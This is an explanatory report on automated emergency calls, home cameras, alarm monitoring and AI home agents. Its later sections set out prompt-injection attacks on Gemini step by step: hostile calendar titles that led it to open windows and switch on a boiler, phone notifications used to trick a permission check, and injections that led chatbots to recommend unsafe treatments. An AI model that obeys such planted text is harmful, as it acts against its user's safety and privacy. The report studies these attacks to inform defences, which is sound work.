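The driver could not have survived his injuries, so the delay did not cause his death. But Charles heard evidence that false alarms from phones and watches were common, that their locations were often inaccurate, and that police did not know enough about the technology. The staff looked for the signs they expected from a human caller, such as a request for help or a voice in the background, which an unconscious person alone in a car can't provide. They should have given very little weight to silence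 on the line, because the recorded message had already said that the driver wasn't responding.

A home agent could at least answer the operator's questions, but that would not help much if the control room treated all automated calls as probable mistakes.

### The Android surge of 2023

Android's Emergency SOS feature calls for help when someone presses the power button five times. This lets owners call without looking at the screen, but rubbing against a pocket, bag or bicycle mount can also press the button. In 2023 the default version gave the owner five seconds to cancel before it dialled, so a phone in a pocket could place the call without anyone noticing.

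The feature already existed, but an update to Android 13 brought it to many more phones, according to 9to5Google, and accidental calls rose sharply. AppleInsider's *Android has an emergency call false positive problem too* reported that Devon and Cornwall Police in England received 169 silent emergency calls in 19 hours on one Sunday in June 2023. Each could take up to 20 minutes to handle, so together they could have taken up to 56 hours of staff time, equivalent to about three people working the entire 19 hours.

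On June 29, 2023, Minnesota Attorney General Keith Ellison wrote to the head of Alphabet, Google's parent company, asking for an immediate fix. According to *Attorney General Ellison urges Google to resolve issue* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2023), Minneapolis was receiving thousands of extra accidental calls a month, Anoka County was receiving hundreds a day, and the number in Otter Tail County had doubled in a year. Ellison pointed out that call-takers may have to send police to check on a silent call if they cannot confirm it was an accident.

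Google changed the default so that the phone would call only after its owner touched and held the screen for three seconds, rather than calling unless the owner cancelled a countdown. Google extended this to its Pixel Watch in January 2025, according to Android Authority. Owners can still choose the five-second countdown.

After the change from a countdown to touch and hold, the phone no longer calls if the owner does nothing. The countdown suits someone who has pressed the button five times and then collapsed. Touch and hold stops pocket calls, but a person who is injured or hiding from an attacker could be unable to take the second step. Touch and hold would make no sense for a loss-of-pulse alarm, whose purpose is to call for someone who can't respond.

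It is hard to tell how much the change helped, because accidental calls have many causes and few centres publish counts. Accidental calls still happen, though. Dispatchers in Texas County, Missouri, had over 900 hang-ups, open lines and accidental calls in the year to July 2026 (Culley, 2026, *911 column*). That is about two and a half a day in one rural county, but the total includes people who dialled by hand and hung up.

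Companies keep adding triggers. Google's Pixel Watch 5 detects breathing emergencies, according to Tom's Guide (2026). Mehta (2026), in *Android could soon let you trigger Emergency SOS without touching your phone*, found signs in Google's code of an unreleased voice trigger that may respond when someone says "help" three times. It could summon help for the woman if she fell out of reach of her phone, but a television drama or a recording that someone plays near her kitchen microphone might also set it off.

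### How accidents become a denial of service

A denial-of-service attack sends a system so much traffic that it can't serve its real users. The traffic can be data requests to a website or phone calls to a dispatch centre, where the scarce resource is the call-takers' attention.

Suppose a centre has ten call-takers and each call lasts three minutes. Each person can handle 20 calls an hour, so the centre can handle 200. Now suppose 20,000 people in the area wear watches that each place one false call every 100 hours. The watches would place 200 false calls an hour, leaving the centre no capacity for real emergencies.

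Delays start well before that point because calls arrive at random and bunch together. The next example assumes that the centre gets 150 genuine calls an hour, that handling times vary and that nobody hangs up. It estimates waiting times with the Erlang C formula, a standard method for call centres.

| False calls per hour | Total calls per hour | Average wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 22 seconds |
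| 20 | 170 | About 1 minute |
| 40 | 190 | About 5 minutes |
| 50 or more | 200 or more | Keeps growing |

With forty false calls an hour, the centre still has some spare capacity in theory, but the average caller waits five minutes. At the assumed rate, it would take only 4,000 watches to produce that many false calls. If each false call took 20 minutes, as some did in Britain, even fewer watches would cause the same delay.

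A watch that makes one false call in 100 hours is far worse than normal. In Google's pulse studies, the rate was one in about 190,000 hours, at which 20,000 watches would produce only two or three false calls a day. To overload a centre, many devices have to go wrong at the same time, which can happen because they run the same software. A bad update could raise the error rate of every watch of one model overnight, and a ski weekend puts hundreds of them in the same unusual conditions. Route Fifty's *Call centers continue to field AI-generated 911 calls* reported that Waukesha County, Wisconsin, received more than 300 accidental alerts over one weekend in 2023.

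An attacker who found a way to trigger many devices could cause the same overload on purpose. The dispatch centre would struggle to tell the attack from an accident, because each call would come from a real device, with a valid number and a plausible location, and would play the manufacturer's own recording. The calls might all come from one model, but a faulty update could also cause that. This example is not based on a published case. I inferred it from the fact that the centre receives only the call and cannot see what triggered it.

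Filtering is difficult for the same reason. A centre could ask callers to press 1 if they need help, which would stop nearly all pocket calls. But Apple says that some local emergency systems already require a response like this and that its crash feature cannot give one, so the filter would also stop calls for unconscious drivers. Ignoring every call from the affected model would also miss some owners who were really hurt.

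The manufacturer is better placed than any single dispatch centre to notice the problem, because it may be able to see that a new software version is causing unusual numbers of calls across the country. It can also withdraw the update. Companies that let home agents place emergency calls should probably monitor for this from the start and have an agreed contact at the emergency services. A faulty model update, or a hidden instruction in a message that many agents process, could affect thousands of households at once. Suspending the feature would leave people without help they rely on, so the company would have to tell them immediately.

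### Assistants that judge the emergency

Google's AI assistant, Gemini, can make ordinary calls through an Android phone to a contact, a business or any number the user gives it. Users can allow it to do so while the phone is locked. Google's *Make calls with the Gemini mobile app on Android* tells people not to use this feature for emergency services and to dial from the phone's own calling app instead. But the same document includes calling the nearest hospital as a sample request, so a frightened user could easily come close to using Gemini in the way Google warns against.

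Other assistants advise people whether to seek help, which can matter as much as placing the call. In February 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, published a test of OpenAI's newly launched ChatGPT Health. *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes 60 written cases from 21 medical specialties. Three doctors decided how urgent each case was. The researchers ran each case under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 interactions, varying the patient's race and gender, access to care, and whether someone played down the symptoms.

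ChatGPT Health handled textbook strokes and severe allergic reactions well, but its advice was not urgent enough in more than half of its responses to cases that doctors had classed as emergencies. In an asthma case, it identified early signs of respiratory failure and still advised waiting. According to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026), it also told 64.8% of people in low-risk cases to seek immediate care. An agent with the same tendencies would miss some real emergencies and add to the number of unnecessary calls.

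In borderline cases, the tool was much more likely to recommend less urgent care if the patient mentioned that friends weren't worried (odds ratio 11.7), according to heise online's *ChatGPT Health*. For example, if the tool recommended less urgent care 5% of the time without that comment, it would do so about 38% of the time with it.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) traces the headline figure for missed emergencies, 51.6%, to four of the 60 cases, the only ones for which the emergency department was the single acceptable answer. Two described an asthma attack, and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Each case had 16 versions, and ChatGPT Health's advice was not urgent enough in 33 of the 64 responses. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33. A doctor who reviewed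 the asthma cases for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not agree that the patient had to go to the emergency department at once.

Six other AI models were also tested on the four cases in several formats. They missed 17% with the original prompt, which made them choose one of four levels of urgency. They missed 50% when they received the same facts in a patient's words and could answer freely, and 21% when they received the patient's words but had to choose a level. Every free answer counted as a miss advised the patient to get seen the same day, often with instructions to go to the emergency department if a test result was bad or the symptoms returned.

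This criticism of the original test is convincing when the patient is sitting at a keyboard. "Check your blood sugar now, and go to hospital if it is high" can be good advice, and the patient can come back with the result. The woman on the kitchen floor can't check anything, and if an agent asks her a question and waits for the answer, she may get no help until her daughter happens to ring.

The forced choice is therefore closer to a home agent's situation, since the agent eventually either calls or doesn't. In a version of the diabetic case with symptoms but no test results, the models chose the emergency department in all 12 forced-choice responses, but in at most half of the free ones. Developers could require the agent to decide whether to call after a short deadline, and to count silence as a reason to call. This would not fix the asthma case without measurements, where the models mostly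 chose a less urgent level in every format.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, published in November 2026, tested models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5's advice was not urgent enough in 8% of 50 responses to high-risk cases, compared with 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1. These rates are much lower than 52%, but the cases were different, so the comparison doesn't measure progress since February.

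Having the agent call a human whenever it is unsure works only if it can detect its own uncertainty. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found 23 responses that underestimated a psychiatric emergency, and the chatbots had rated their confidence as high in all 23. They gave a high confidence rating in nearly 96% of all rated responses, which makes the rating almost useless as a warning.

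### Alerting a chosen person

OpenAI has taken a slower approach to emergencies that come up in conversation. Its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (May 7, 2026) describes an optional feature for adults who may be at risk of harming themselves. The user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring later finds signs of a serious risk, ChatGPT tells the user it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person.

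A small team of trained reviewers then examines the situation. OpenAI aims to complete this review in under an hour. If the reviewers agree that the situation may be serious, the contact receives a short message by e-mail, text or app. The message gives the general reason and encourages the contact to check in, but contains no quotations or transcript. Users can change or remove their contact at any time.

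The watch's design is much better for a physical collapse. Shah and Sunshine say that the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest falls by 7–10% for every minute without resuscitation, so help would come too late after an hour's review. A conversation about self-harm is harder to interpret than a missing pulse, and a call from a friend may do more good than a police visit. But some people will need help within minutes, and an hour is too long for them. ChatGPT still directs users to crisis lines and emergency services when appropriate.

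Human review should also reduce false alarms, and its mistakes do less harm. If a reviewer misjudges a conversation, a friend makes an awkward phone call, whereas a false alarm from a watch takes up a dispatcher's time while other callers wait. In the Mount Sinai test, ChatGPT Health's automatic crisis messages appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when someone described a specific plan for self-harm, which suggests why OpenAI would want people involved.

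But putting a person between the patient and the ambulance can introduce new errors. *Derek Burt* (Taylor, 2026), a coroner's report, describes the death of an 81-year-old man in West Sussex, England, who was bleeding heavily from his ankle. His wife could not leave her bed, so she pressed her wrist alarm. A monitoring centre operator answered nearly six minutes later and called an ambulance, but did not mention that the wife couldn't reach a phone. When she reported that her husband was no longer responding and was breathing strangely, the operator did not pass that on either.

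Over the next half hour, about 15 calls went to phones that the wife could not answer. Crews arrived 47 minutes after she pressed the button. A pathologist said the bleeding was survivable with a tourniquet. The ambulance service could have been connected to her directly through the alarm unit in her bedroom, but nobody used it for that. This is a reason for an agent to connect the dispatcher to the room and keep the line open, instead of summarising what it has heard and ending the call.

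The two designs expose private information to different people. Google's watch processes sensor data on the wrist and sends nothing until an emergency, when it gives a public agency the wearer's location and a sentence about their condition. With Trusted Contact, the friend learns very little, but OpenAI's systems monitor the conversation, and its reviewers presumably read at least some of it. A home agent with cameras could expose private information to both company staff and a public agency if the staff had to watch footage of the woman's kitchen before the agent could call for help.

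A controlling relative could misuse either design, though this is an inference from how the features work, not from reported cases. They could pressure the woman into nominating them for Trusted Contact. They would then learn that she had talked about harming herself, perhaps because of how they treated her. The short alert gives some protection, since it doesn't reveal what she said about them. She can remove them in the settings, but they might check her phone. She can also have only one contact, so they would take the place of someone who might help.

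With a watch, the relative could press "I'm OK" while she lay unconscious, or talk over the quieter recording and tell the dispatcher that the call was a mistake. The dispatcher would probably believe them, because officials ask people who call by accident to stay on the line and explain, and most people who do so are telling the truth.

A home agent might be even easier to mislead, because it takes explanations into account. If the relative told it that the woman often lies down on the kitchen floor, that could have the same effect as the friends' reassurance in the ChatGPT Health test. When its sensors indicate a collapse, the agent should give such remarks little weight and try to get an answer from the woman herself. While she is well, she could decide who may cancel an emergency call for her, and have the agent tell her daughter whenever someone cancels one.

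## Stolen camera accounts and monitored home alarms

A home agent needs cameras to tell whether someone has fallen or broken in, and anyone who gets into the camera account can watch the same video. In December 2020, the FBI's *Recent Swatting Attacks Targeting Residents With Camera and Voice-Capable Smart Devices* warned that hoaxers were using stolen passwords to log in to home cameras and speakers. The hoaxers then reported a crime at the same address, watched the police arrive and talked to the officers through the devices.

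Prosecutors later described one week of these attacks, in November 2020. According to Engadget's *Two people charged with hacking Ring security cameras to livestream swattings*, Kya Nelson and James McCarty got into 12 cameras in nine states, all made by Ring, Amazon's home security company. In West Covina, California, a caller posing as a child told police that her parents were drinking and had fired about seven shots inside the house. Officers ordered the residents out at gunpoint while Nelson threatened and taunted the officers through the doorbell.

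Both men pleaded guilty to conspiracy. McCarty received seven years in prison in June 2024, a sentence that also covered separate charges in Arizona. Nelson received 44 months in 2025, according to *Wisconsin Man Sentenced to More Than 3½ Years in Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Central District of California.

### Why an e-mail password opened the camera

Nelson obtained usernames and passwords for Yahoo e-mail accounts, and the group checked whether each victim also had a Ring account with the same address and password. Many people reuse passwords because they can't remember dozens of different ones, so a password stolen from one company often works at another. Ring's servers were unlikely to reject a login with the right password, so the group did not have to break Ring's software.

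The camera made the hoax more dangerous because officers looking for a gunman may take threats they hear from the house as proof that the call was true. The hoaxers also streamed the camera's video of the police response on social media, and McCarty posted a message taking credit for a hoax in Florida.

CPO Magazine reported that Ring helped victims recover their accounts and forced customers to enable a second login step (two-factor authentication). The FBI recommends using a mobile number for that step and advises against using a second e-mail account. This advice fits the Ring cases, where a login code sent to a victim's Yahoo address would have arrived in a mailbox that Nelson could open.

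A hacker with access to the 81-year-old woman's kitchen camera might hear her give her alarm password over the phone. If her home agent obeyed any voice in the room, the hacker could also give it orders through the camera's speaker. Both attacks are inferred from how the devices work. Her daughter's login needs the same protection as her own because it gives access to the same cameras.

### One customer's key to 7,000 vacuums

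A unique password would not have protected owners of the Romo, a robot vacuum with cameras and microphones made by the Chinese company DJI. To steer a Romo with a game controller, software engineer Sammy Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant in early 2026 to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. Azdoufal extracted the token that proved ownership of that one vacuum, but the servers gave Azdoufal an owner's access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries (Lichtenberg, 2026, *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*). Azdoufal could see floor plans of strangers' homes and could have watched and listened inside them.

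Authentication means checking who is asking, and authorisation means checking what that person may access. DJI's servers authenticated Azdoufal correctly but failed to check which vacuums the token covered.

According to DroneXL (2026), the fault was in how DJI's central server controlled access to messages. Each vacuum sends its messages to the server under a label called a topic, and an owner's app should be able to subscribe only to the topics of that owner's vacuum. DJI's server let any logged-in customer subscribe with a wildcard, a symbol that matches every topic. Azdoufal's software collected more than 100,000 messages in nine minutes. DJI had encrypted the connections, but that only protects data on its way to and from the server, and the server itself was sending data to the wrong customer.

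DJI says in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that it found the problem in late January, has fixed it, and saw no evidence that anyone misused customers' data. But DroneXL, citing The Verge, reports that shortly before Azdoufal showed that thousands of vacuums were still responding, a DJI spokesperson said the company had fixed the flaw. The first update had not reached every server. DJI also says the Romo holds several security certifications, so a buyer can't assume that a certificate rules out this kind of fault.

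Owners can change a reused password, but they will rarely know about a missing check on a company's server and can't fix it. This matters for home agents because one company may hold the credentials for many households' cameras, mail and medical records. Narrow permissions would limit the damage from a stolen login. For example, the daughter's account could let her view the front door but not cancel an alarm, though this works only if the server enforces the limit.

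### From the sensor to the police

When a monitored alarm goes off, staff at a monitoring centre can check the signal before police set out. In AT&T Connected Life, which launched in the United States in December 2025 (AT&T, 2025), Google supplies the cameras and smart-home software, AT&T the mobile network, and Abode the monitoring centre.

AT&T's *Learn about professional monitoring provided by Abode* describes what happens when a sensor detects a possible burglary:

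1. The app alerts the household, which has one minute to disarm the system, disable the alarm or verify it.
2. If nobody responds, an Abode agent takes over and can view images or video clips of the event.
3. If the agent sees nothing suspicious, they start calling the emergency contacts and ask for a name and PIN. If the first contact doesn't answer, or someone gives the wrong PIN, the agent asks the authorities to respond.
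4. If someone disarms the system after that, Abode tells the authorities, who decide whether to go anyway.

Each party can check something different. The sensor detects only that a door has opened, but the woman knows whether she opened it. The Abode agent can look at a clip and check a PIN. The dispatch centre mostly relies on Abode, and the police are the first to check in person. For a panic or medical alarm, Abode sends help first and calls the contacts afterwards.

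The weak point is the app, where tapping "Verify alarm" makes Abode dispatch the authorities and begin calling contacts, while tapping "Disable alarm" makes it take no further action. An attacker with a stolen account could probably silence a real burglar alarm, or send police to a house where nothing is wrong without speaking to a dispatcher. The PIN would give little protection, because Abode asks for it only when it calls someone. AT&T's instructions suggest that this attack is possible, but they don't describe a case of it.

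The woman could also struggle to find out who was responsible for a mistake. Under AT&T's terms, third parties provide the monitoring and AT&T accepts no responsibility for it.

### Alarm scores and automatic transfer

A dispatcher who receives dozens of burglar alarms a day needs to know which ones are likely to be real. The Monitoring Association, the trade body for American monitoring centres, has developed a scoring standard for this with public safety officials. The Monitoring Association's *ANSI/TMA-AVS-01 2024 Alarm Validation Scoring Standard* defines five levels:

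| Level | What the monitoring centre knows |
|---|---|
| 0 | There is no reason to call the dispatch centre |
| 1 | An alarm has gone off, with little or no other information |
| 2 | Someone is there, or very probably is, but their intentions are unknown |
| 3 | There is a confirmed threat to property |
| 4 | There is a confirmed threat to life |

The Monitoring Association's *Alarm Validation Scoring (AVS) Standard* (2024, marked-up revision) starts every burglar alarm at level 1. An unknown person on video raises it to level 2, broken glass to level 3 and a fight to level 4. At the lower levels, the monitoring centre tries to reach the customer before calling the police, but at level 4 it calls them immediately. The standard scores only burglar alarms, so a report that the woman has fallen would not get a score.

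Software can also change the score, because the standard accepts video analysis as evidence of a person even "where the video/audio is not presented to an operator". Software can confirm a threat to life, or confirm that there is no threat, in which case nobody calls the police. When an operator phones the dispatch centre, the prescribed opening sentence includes the company, the type of property and the alarm level. In that sentence, the operator doesn't have to say whether a person or a program made the judgement. A dispatcher who hears "Level 2 with confirmed Human Presence" could easily assume that somebody saw a burglar.

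The monitoring centre has to keep the original media on which a score is based. This will help an investigator later, but not the dispatcher who has to decide now.

Many alarms now reach dispatchers without a phone call. The ASAP Service, also from The Monitoring Association, sends alarm details directly to the dispatch centre's computer. Monitoring companies verify the addresses in advance, according to the trade magazine SDM. Security Informed (2025) reported that companies using the service monitor about 80% of American alarm systems, although each dispatch centre also has to join.

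The Monitoring Association says the service saves about two minutes per call. Oklahoma City, which was preparing to connect its dispatch system, received nearly 40,000 alarm notifications in 2025, according to Security World's *Oklahoma City Speeds Emergency Response With ASAP Service*. At two minutes per notification, the city would save about 1,300 hours of staff time a year.

Automatic transfer should also make it harder to impersonate an alarm company, because a hoaxer can't join the service by phoning the dispatch centre. But it can't correct a false signal that starts in the home. If someone with a stolen account triggers an alarm, the service will deliver it quickly and with a verified address. The dispatcher also loses the chance to ask the operator what the video showed.

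### When an AI model describes the video

On November 4, 2026, Google announced that the camera features of Gemini for Home were coming to AT&T Connected Life (Chen, 2026, *Gemini for Home Joins AT&T Smart Security Platform*). The features describe recordings in text, such as a notification that someone left a package on the porch or a daily summary, called Home Brief, of everything the cameras recorded. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features* tells users that they don't need to open every recorded event to find out what happened. A person may therefore act on a description of footage that no one has watched.

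The monitoring centre does not appear to receive these descriptions. AT&T's *Compare Connected Life service plans* lists them under the customer's Google subscription, separately from Abode's monitoring, and Google makes them available only to adult administrators of the home. AT&T's account of the monitoring process mentions images and video clips but no AI descriptions. The descriptions could still be shared with Abode, but the published evidence suggests that an Abode agent still judges the pictures.

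The descriptions can still influence the monitoring centre indirectly. AT&T includes them only in the plan with Abode's monitoring, so the customers who receive them can also cancel a monitored alarm. Suppose the woman's alarm goes off while her daughter is in a meeting. The daughter's phone shows a message that a person is carrying bags through the kitchen. She assumes that the carer has brought the shopping and taps "Disable alarm" without opening the clip. Abode knows only that an authorised user has cancelled the alarm. It cannot tell that she relied on a program's description, which would have been much the same if the person had been carrying the woman's belongings out.

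Google's documentation describes limits that matter in an emergency. The system can describe screaming, gunshots, breaking glass and loud thuds, but not speech. If the woman called out that she had broken her hip, the description might mention crying but leave out her words. The system also describes sounds only after movement, a person or something similar has started a recording, so it might miss a cry from outside the camera's view. A notification may at first read only "Person seen" and gain its fuller description later, which is a problem when the household has one minute to respond.

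Google's *Gemini for Home* overstates what the system does when it promises a "full, detailed narrative" of events, because the descriptions leave out what people say. It is less clear how often the descriptions are wrong. Diaz (2026) reported in *Google rolls out an update that finally tightens the screws on Gemini* that Google had released a large update after Gemini for Home had been struggling, but those problems were general and don't establish an error rate for the cameras.

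A description is most useful for finding the right clip quickly. A home agent that reports a break-in or a fall should also send the clip and make clear which statements came from software. It should not cancel an alarm because of a description alone. If the agent and Gemini both report a person on the floor based on the same kitchen camera, the dispatcher should treat the two reports as one piece of evidence.

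### What stolen customer data would give a hoaxer

In July 2026, intruders broke into the computer systems of Brinks Home, a Dallas alarm company that monitors more than a million properties. The extortion group ShinyHunters said it got in by voice phishing, in which a caller tricks someone into giving access. According to Circuit Magazine, the attacker in this type of call guides an employee through a Microsoft login step and gains control of the account.

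In its statement, Brinks Home confirms only that an unauthorised party gained access to certain systems. It says alarm monitoring continues without interruption, but it can't yet confirm how the intruders got in or whose information they reached, so the phone call remains the attackers' claim.

The widely reported total of 4.9 million records in the Brinks Home breach combines 1.1 million rows of customer contacts with 3.8 million customer support chat logs, according to Techlicious. One customer can appear in both or have several chats. Have I Been Pwned's *Brinks Home Data Breach* is a better guide to the number of people. The website, which tracks stolen data, counts 732,000 different e-mail addresses in the published data, including those of staff and potential customers. The data also includes names, phone numbers, home addresses, dates of birth, purchases and partial card details.

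ADT, another large alarm company, had a similar breach in April. ADT's *Important Notice About Your Personal Information* says the intruders accessed names, phone numbers and addresses, and in a small percentage of cases dates of birth and parts of Social Security numbers. ADT says they did not access customers' security systems. According to CyberGuy's *ADT data breach exposes customer information*, ShinyHunters claimed to have used voice phishing there too, but ADT has not publicly confirmed this.

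The data that Have I Been Pwned lists for Brinks Home would give a hoaxer the address for a swatting call, the resident's name and a phone number to spoof. The list does not include alarm PINs or camera passwords, so the data alone would not let the hoaxer watch a home or cancel its alarm. The hoaxer could also try the listed e-mail addresses with passwords stolen from other companies, as Nelson's group did with Ring.

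The data would be even more useful to someone calling the woman herself. The caller could claim to be from her alarm company, mention what she had bought, tell her that a sensor had gone off and ask for her PIN. Techlicious reported that Brinks Home advises customers to hang up on unsolicited requests for sensitive information and call the company back on a number they already have.

That is good advice, but a real alarm call can sound almost the same. Abode's agents phone customers to ask for a PIN and send the authorities if they don't get the right one. If the woman or her agent hung up on a genuine call, police might arrive at her door. The agent could avoid this by checking the alarm app while the caller waits. If the app shows no alarm, the agent should withhold the PIN and call the monitoring centre on its usual number.

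## Hidden instructions in calendar invitations and messages

A caller who wants the woman's alarm PIN has to fool her or her agent in conversation, but an attacker using prompt injection can send a message and wait for the agent to process it. In 2025, three researchers used calendar invitations this way to make Gemini open windows and switch on a boiler.

### Why a model can't separate reading from obeying

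A language model works on a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When the woman asks what she has on this week, the agent's software builds that sequence from the developer's rules, the earlier conversation, her question and the entries in her calendar. The model then continues the sequence with either an answer or a command to one of its tools.

The software can put markers around calendar entries to show that they came from outside, and developers train models to give such text less authority. This training produces a strong tendency but not a fixed rule. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *What the model knows but does not say* that models have no formal way to tell instructions from data. Older software often does. For example, a database program can send its command and a customer's name separately, so if a customer types a command into the name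 field, the database stores it as a name and doesn't run it.

A model that ignored every instruction in outside text would be safer but much less useful. A real clinic letter might tell a patient to stop eating at midnight, bring a list of her medicines and phone if she can't come, and she would want her agent to help with all of these. Whether the agent should follow an instruction depends on who wrote it and what the patient would want, and the agent can't determine either from the letter's wording.

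According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), an attacker can place text somewhere the agent will retrieve it, such as a web page, an e-mail or a database record, without having access to the user's conversation with the agent. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. In a direct injection, the hostile instructions arrive in the user's own message, which has more authority over the model. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), a paper on healthcare agents, adds that ordinary tampering with stored data can become a prompt injection because the data later becomes part of a prompt.

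### The calendar invitations

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Gemini's web and mobile apps and Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. They assumed that the attacker knew the victim's e-mail address and had no special training in AI. They typically put the hostile instructions in the title or subject line of an invitation, e-mail or shared document.

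The attack on the home devices had four steps:

1. The attacker's invitation appeared in the victim's calendar.
2. The victim asked Gemini about upcoming events, and Gemini's calendar component fetched the titles, including the hostile one.
3. The component passed its results to the orchestrator, the central model that plans each task and starts the other components.
4. The hostile title told the orchestrator to wait for an ordinary reply. When the victim thanked Gemini, it operated the boiler, the lights or the windows.

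Google had tried to isolate the components by letting only the orchestrator start another component and by keeping each component's working text separate. But the calendar component still returned its results to the orchestrator as free text, which included the attacker's instructions. A further restriction stopped an injection from immediately starting an unrelated component, but the attacker got around it by waiting for the victim to reply.

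The researchers also made Gemini delete calendar events, join a Zoom call that streamed the victim's video, and send the titles of six meetings to an outside server. They list 14 scenarios in all. Two of them, phishing and a worm that spreads by e-mail, extend attacks they had carried out. They took another, disinformation, from an earlier blog post.

They rated each scenario with a method adapted from car security. The impact score is the worst of four ratings, for money, daily life, safety and privacy. The likelihood score is the average of six numbers from 0 to 3, for factors such as the equipment, skill and preparation an attacker needs. Most scenarios averaged 2.5, just above the 2.4 threshold for "very likely".

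| Risk rating | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Critical | Streaming the victim's video, opening windows, stealing e-mails, a worm |
| Very high | Stealing meeting details, phishing |
| High | Abusive messages, switching on the boiler, switching lights, locating the victim |
| Medium | Spam, deleting events, downloading a file |
| Low | Disinformation |

Ten of the 14 scenarios, or 71%, are rated high or worse, although the researchers give the figure as 73%. The ratings assume an ordinary user. Deleting an event gets only a medium rating because the user can easily reverse it, but an 81-year-old who relies on her calendar may not know that a heart scan has disappeared.

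Google already knew that Gemini's home controls could be risky. Commenting on their launch, Willison (2024) quoted the company's warning that they were for convenience, not safety or security. Gemini could not perform some actions on locks, doors, gates and cameras. The window attack undermined the purpose of that restriction, since a burglar can also get in through an open window.

Nassi and colleagues told Google about the attacks on February 22, 2025. In a statement that June, Google said it had added more user confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers, programs that try to recognise injected instructions. It called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them working on Google's products.

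### The phone notifications

Or Yair, one of the three researchers, then looked for a way past the new defences. *Gemini's Secret Affair*, published on June 3, 2026 by his employer, the security company SafeBreach, reports that Gemini, which can read notifications aloud on Android phones, treated their text as possible instructions. An attacker therefore only had to send a message to the phone through an app such as WhatsApp or Slack, or by ordinary text.

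In the simplest attack, Yair made Gemini announce an invented message from one of the victim's real contacts. The attacker didn't need to know any names, because Gemini could take one from the other notifications. The woman could hear her own assistant say that her daughter wants her to cancel tomorrow's appointment. She could then phone the clinic and cancel it herself, and no safeguard on the agent's actions would prevent that.

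Operating devices was harder. Gemini refused every time Yair tried the old method of waiting for an ordinary reply. Yair concluded from trial and error that a security check was comparing the user's "yes" with Gemini's previous output to see whether the user had agreed to the action. Yair then made Gemini include the real permission question in a form the user would not hear or understand, alongside a harmless question. When the user said "yes" to the harmless question, the check accepted it as permission to open the windows.

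The method also reached features that the invitations had not. Gemini saved a false name for the user in its long-term memory and set up a daily task to read recent messages. That memory is tied to the account, so a false entry made through the phone would also affect Gemini on the user's other devices.

SafeBreach reported the problem to Google on August 17, 2025, and Google confirmed on November 14 that improvements to its classifier had stopped these attacks. The Hacker News (2026) reported that there is no evidence anyone used the technique on real victims. The fix is on Google's servers, so users don't have to install anything. They can also stop Gemini from reading notifications by disconnecting its Utilities app.

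The fix makes these particular attacks much less of a concern today. But less than six months after the first report to Google, Yair found a way around a confirmation step that had been added to stop such attacks.

### What could happen in the woman's home

The woman's agent would process much more outside text than calendar titles, including letters from the clinic, appointment invitations, notes from past visits and messages from her carers. It might also be able to phone for help, cancel an alarm, change an appointment, send records and unlock the door.

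The pairings in this table are inferences from how the systems work. None of them comes from a reported case.

| Outside text | Who could write it | What the agent might do | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment invitation | Anyone with her e-mail address, if her calendar accepts all invitations | Cancel a booking through the clinic's portal | She misses a scan |
| Letter that seems to come from the clinic | Anyone who can imitate the clinic | Send her medicine list to an outside address | Her private data leaks |
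| Carer's message | The carer, or someone with the carer's phone | Report that she has collapsed | An ambulance comes for nothing |
| Phone notification | Anyone who can message her phone | Treat the next fall alert as a test | Nobody responds to a real fall |
| Visit note | Clinic staff, or someone who has planted an entry in her records | Give an ambulance crew a false allergy list | She gets the wrong treatment |

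The first two are closest to what researchers have done. Nassi and colleagues deleted events and sent meeting titles to an outside server. Deleting an event from the woman's calendar, however, would not cancel her appointment with the clinic. To cancel it, the attacker would need the agent to use the portal or phone the front desk.

A leak can happen only if the agent processes the attacker's text, has access to the user's records and can send data out. Removing any one of these conditions prevents it. Sending data out is probably the easiest to restrict, because the user needs to share the records with only a few people. The restriction also has to cover web browsing, since the calendar attack sent out meeting titles by opening a web address that contained them.

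A false emergency call is further from what the published experiments covered, because Google tells people not to use Gemini for emergency calls. An agent built to make emergency calls would make a false one possible.

A carer might also openly message the agent to unlock the door or move an appointment, so the agent would have to know which requests people other than its owner may make.

Her calendar settings could stop some of these attacks. Google lets users accept invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they respond by e-mail. The last setting suits her best, as long as the agent can't respond for her. It still wouldn't protect her from a hostile e-mail or from someone she knows.

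### Medical advice under injection

The woman may also ask her agent what to take for a cough. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (JAMA Network Open, December 2025), Lee, Jun and colleagues tested whether an attacker could change the answer.

In each of 12 scenarios, the injection promoted an unsuitable treatment, such as an opioid for a cough or red ginseng for a patient with bleeding. Each dialogue had six turns, and the injection altered the patient's message in the third turn. Some injections used details of the patient's case, while others included invented medical studies or guidelines.

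The researchers ran each scenario three times on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, with and without the injection, which produced 216 dialogues. The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 dialogues with an injection (94.4%). GPT-4o-mini and Gemini each gave it in all 36 of their dialogues, and Claude in 30 of 36. In 75 dialogues, the unsafe recommendation was still there by the sixth turn, after the patient had asked about safety.

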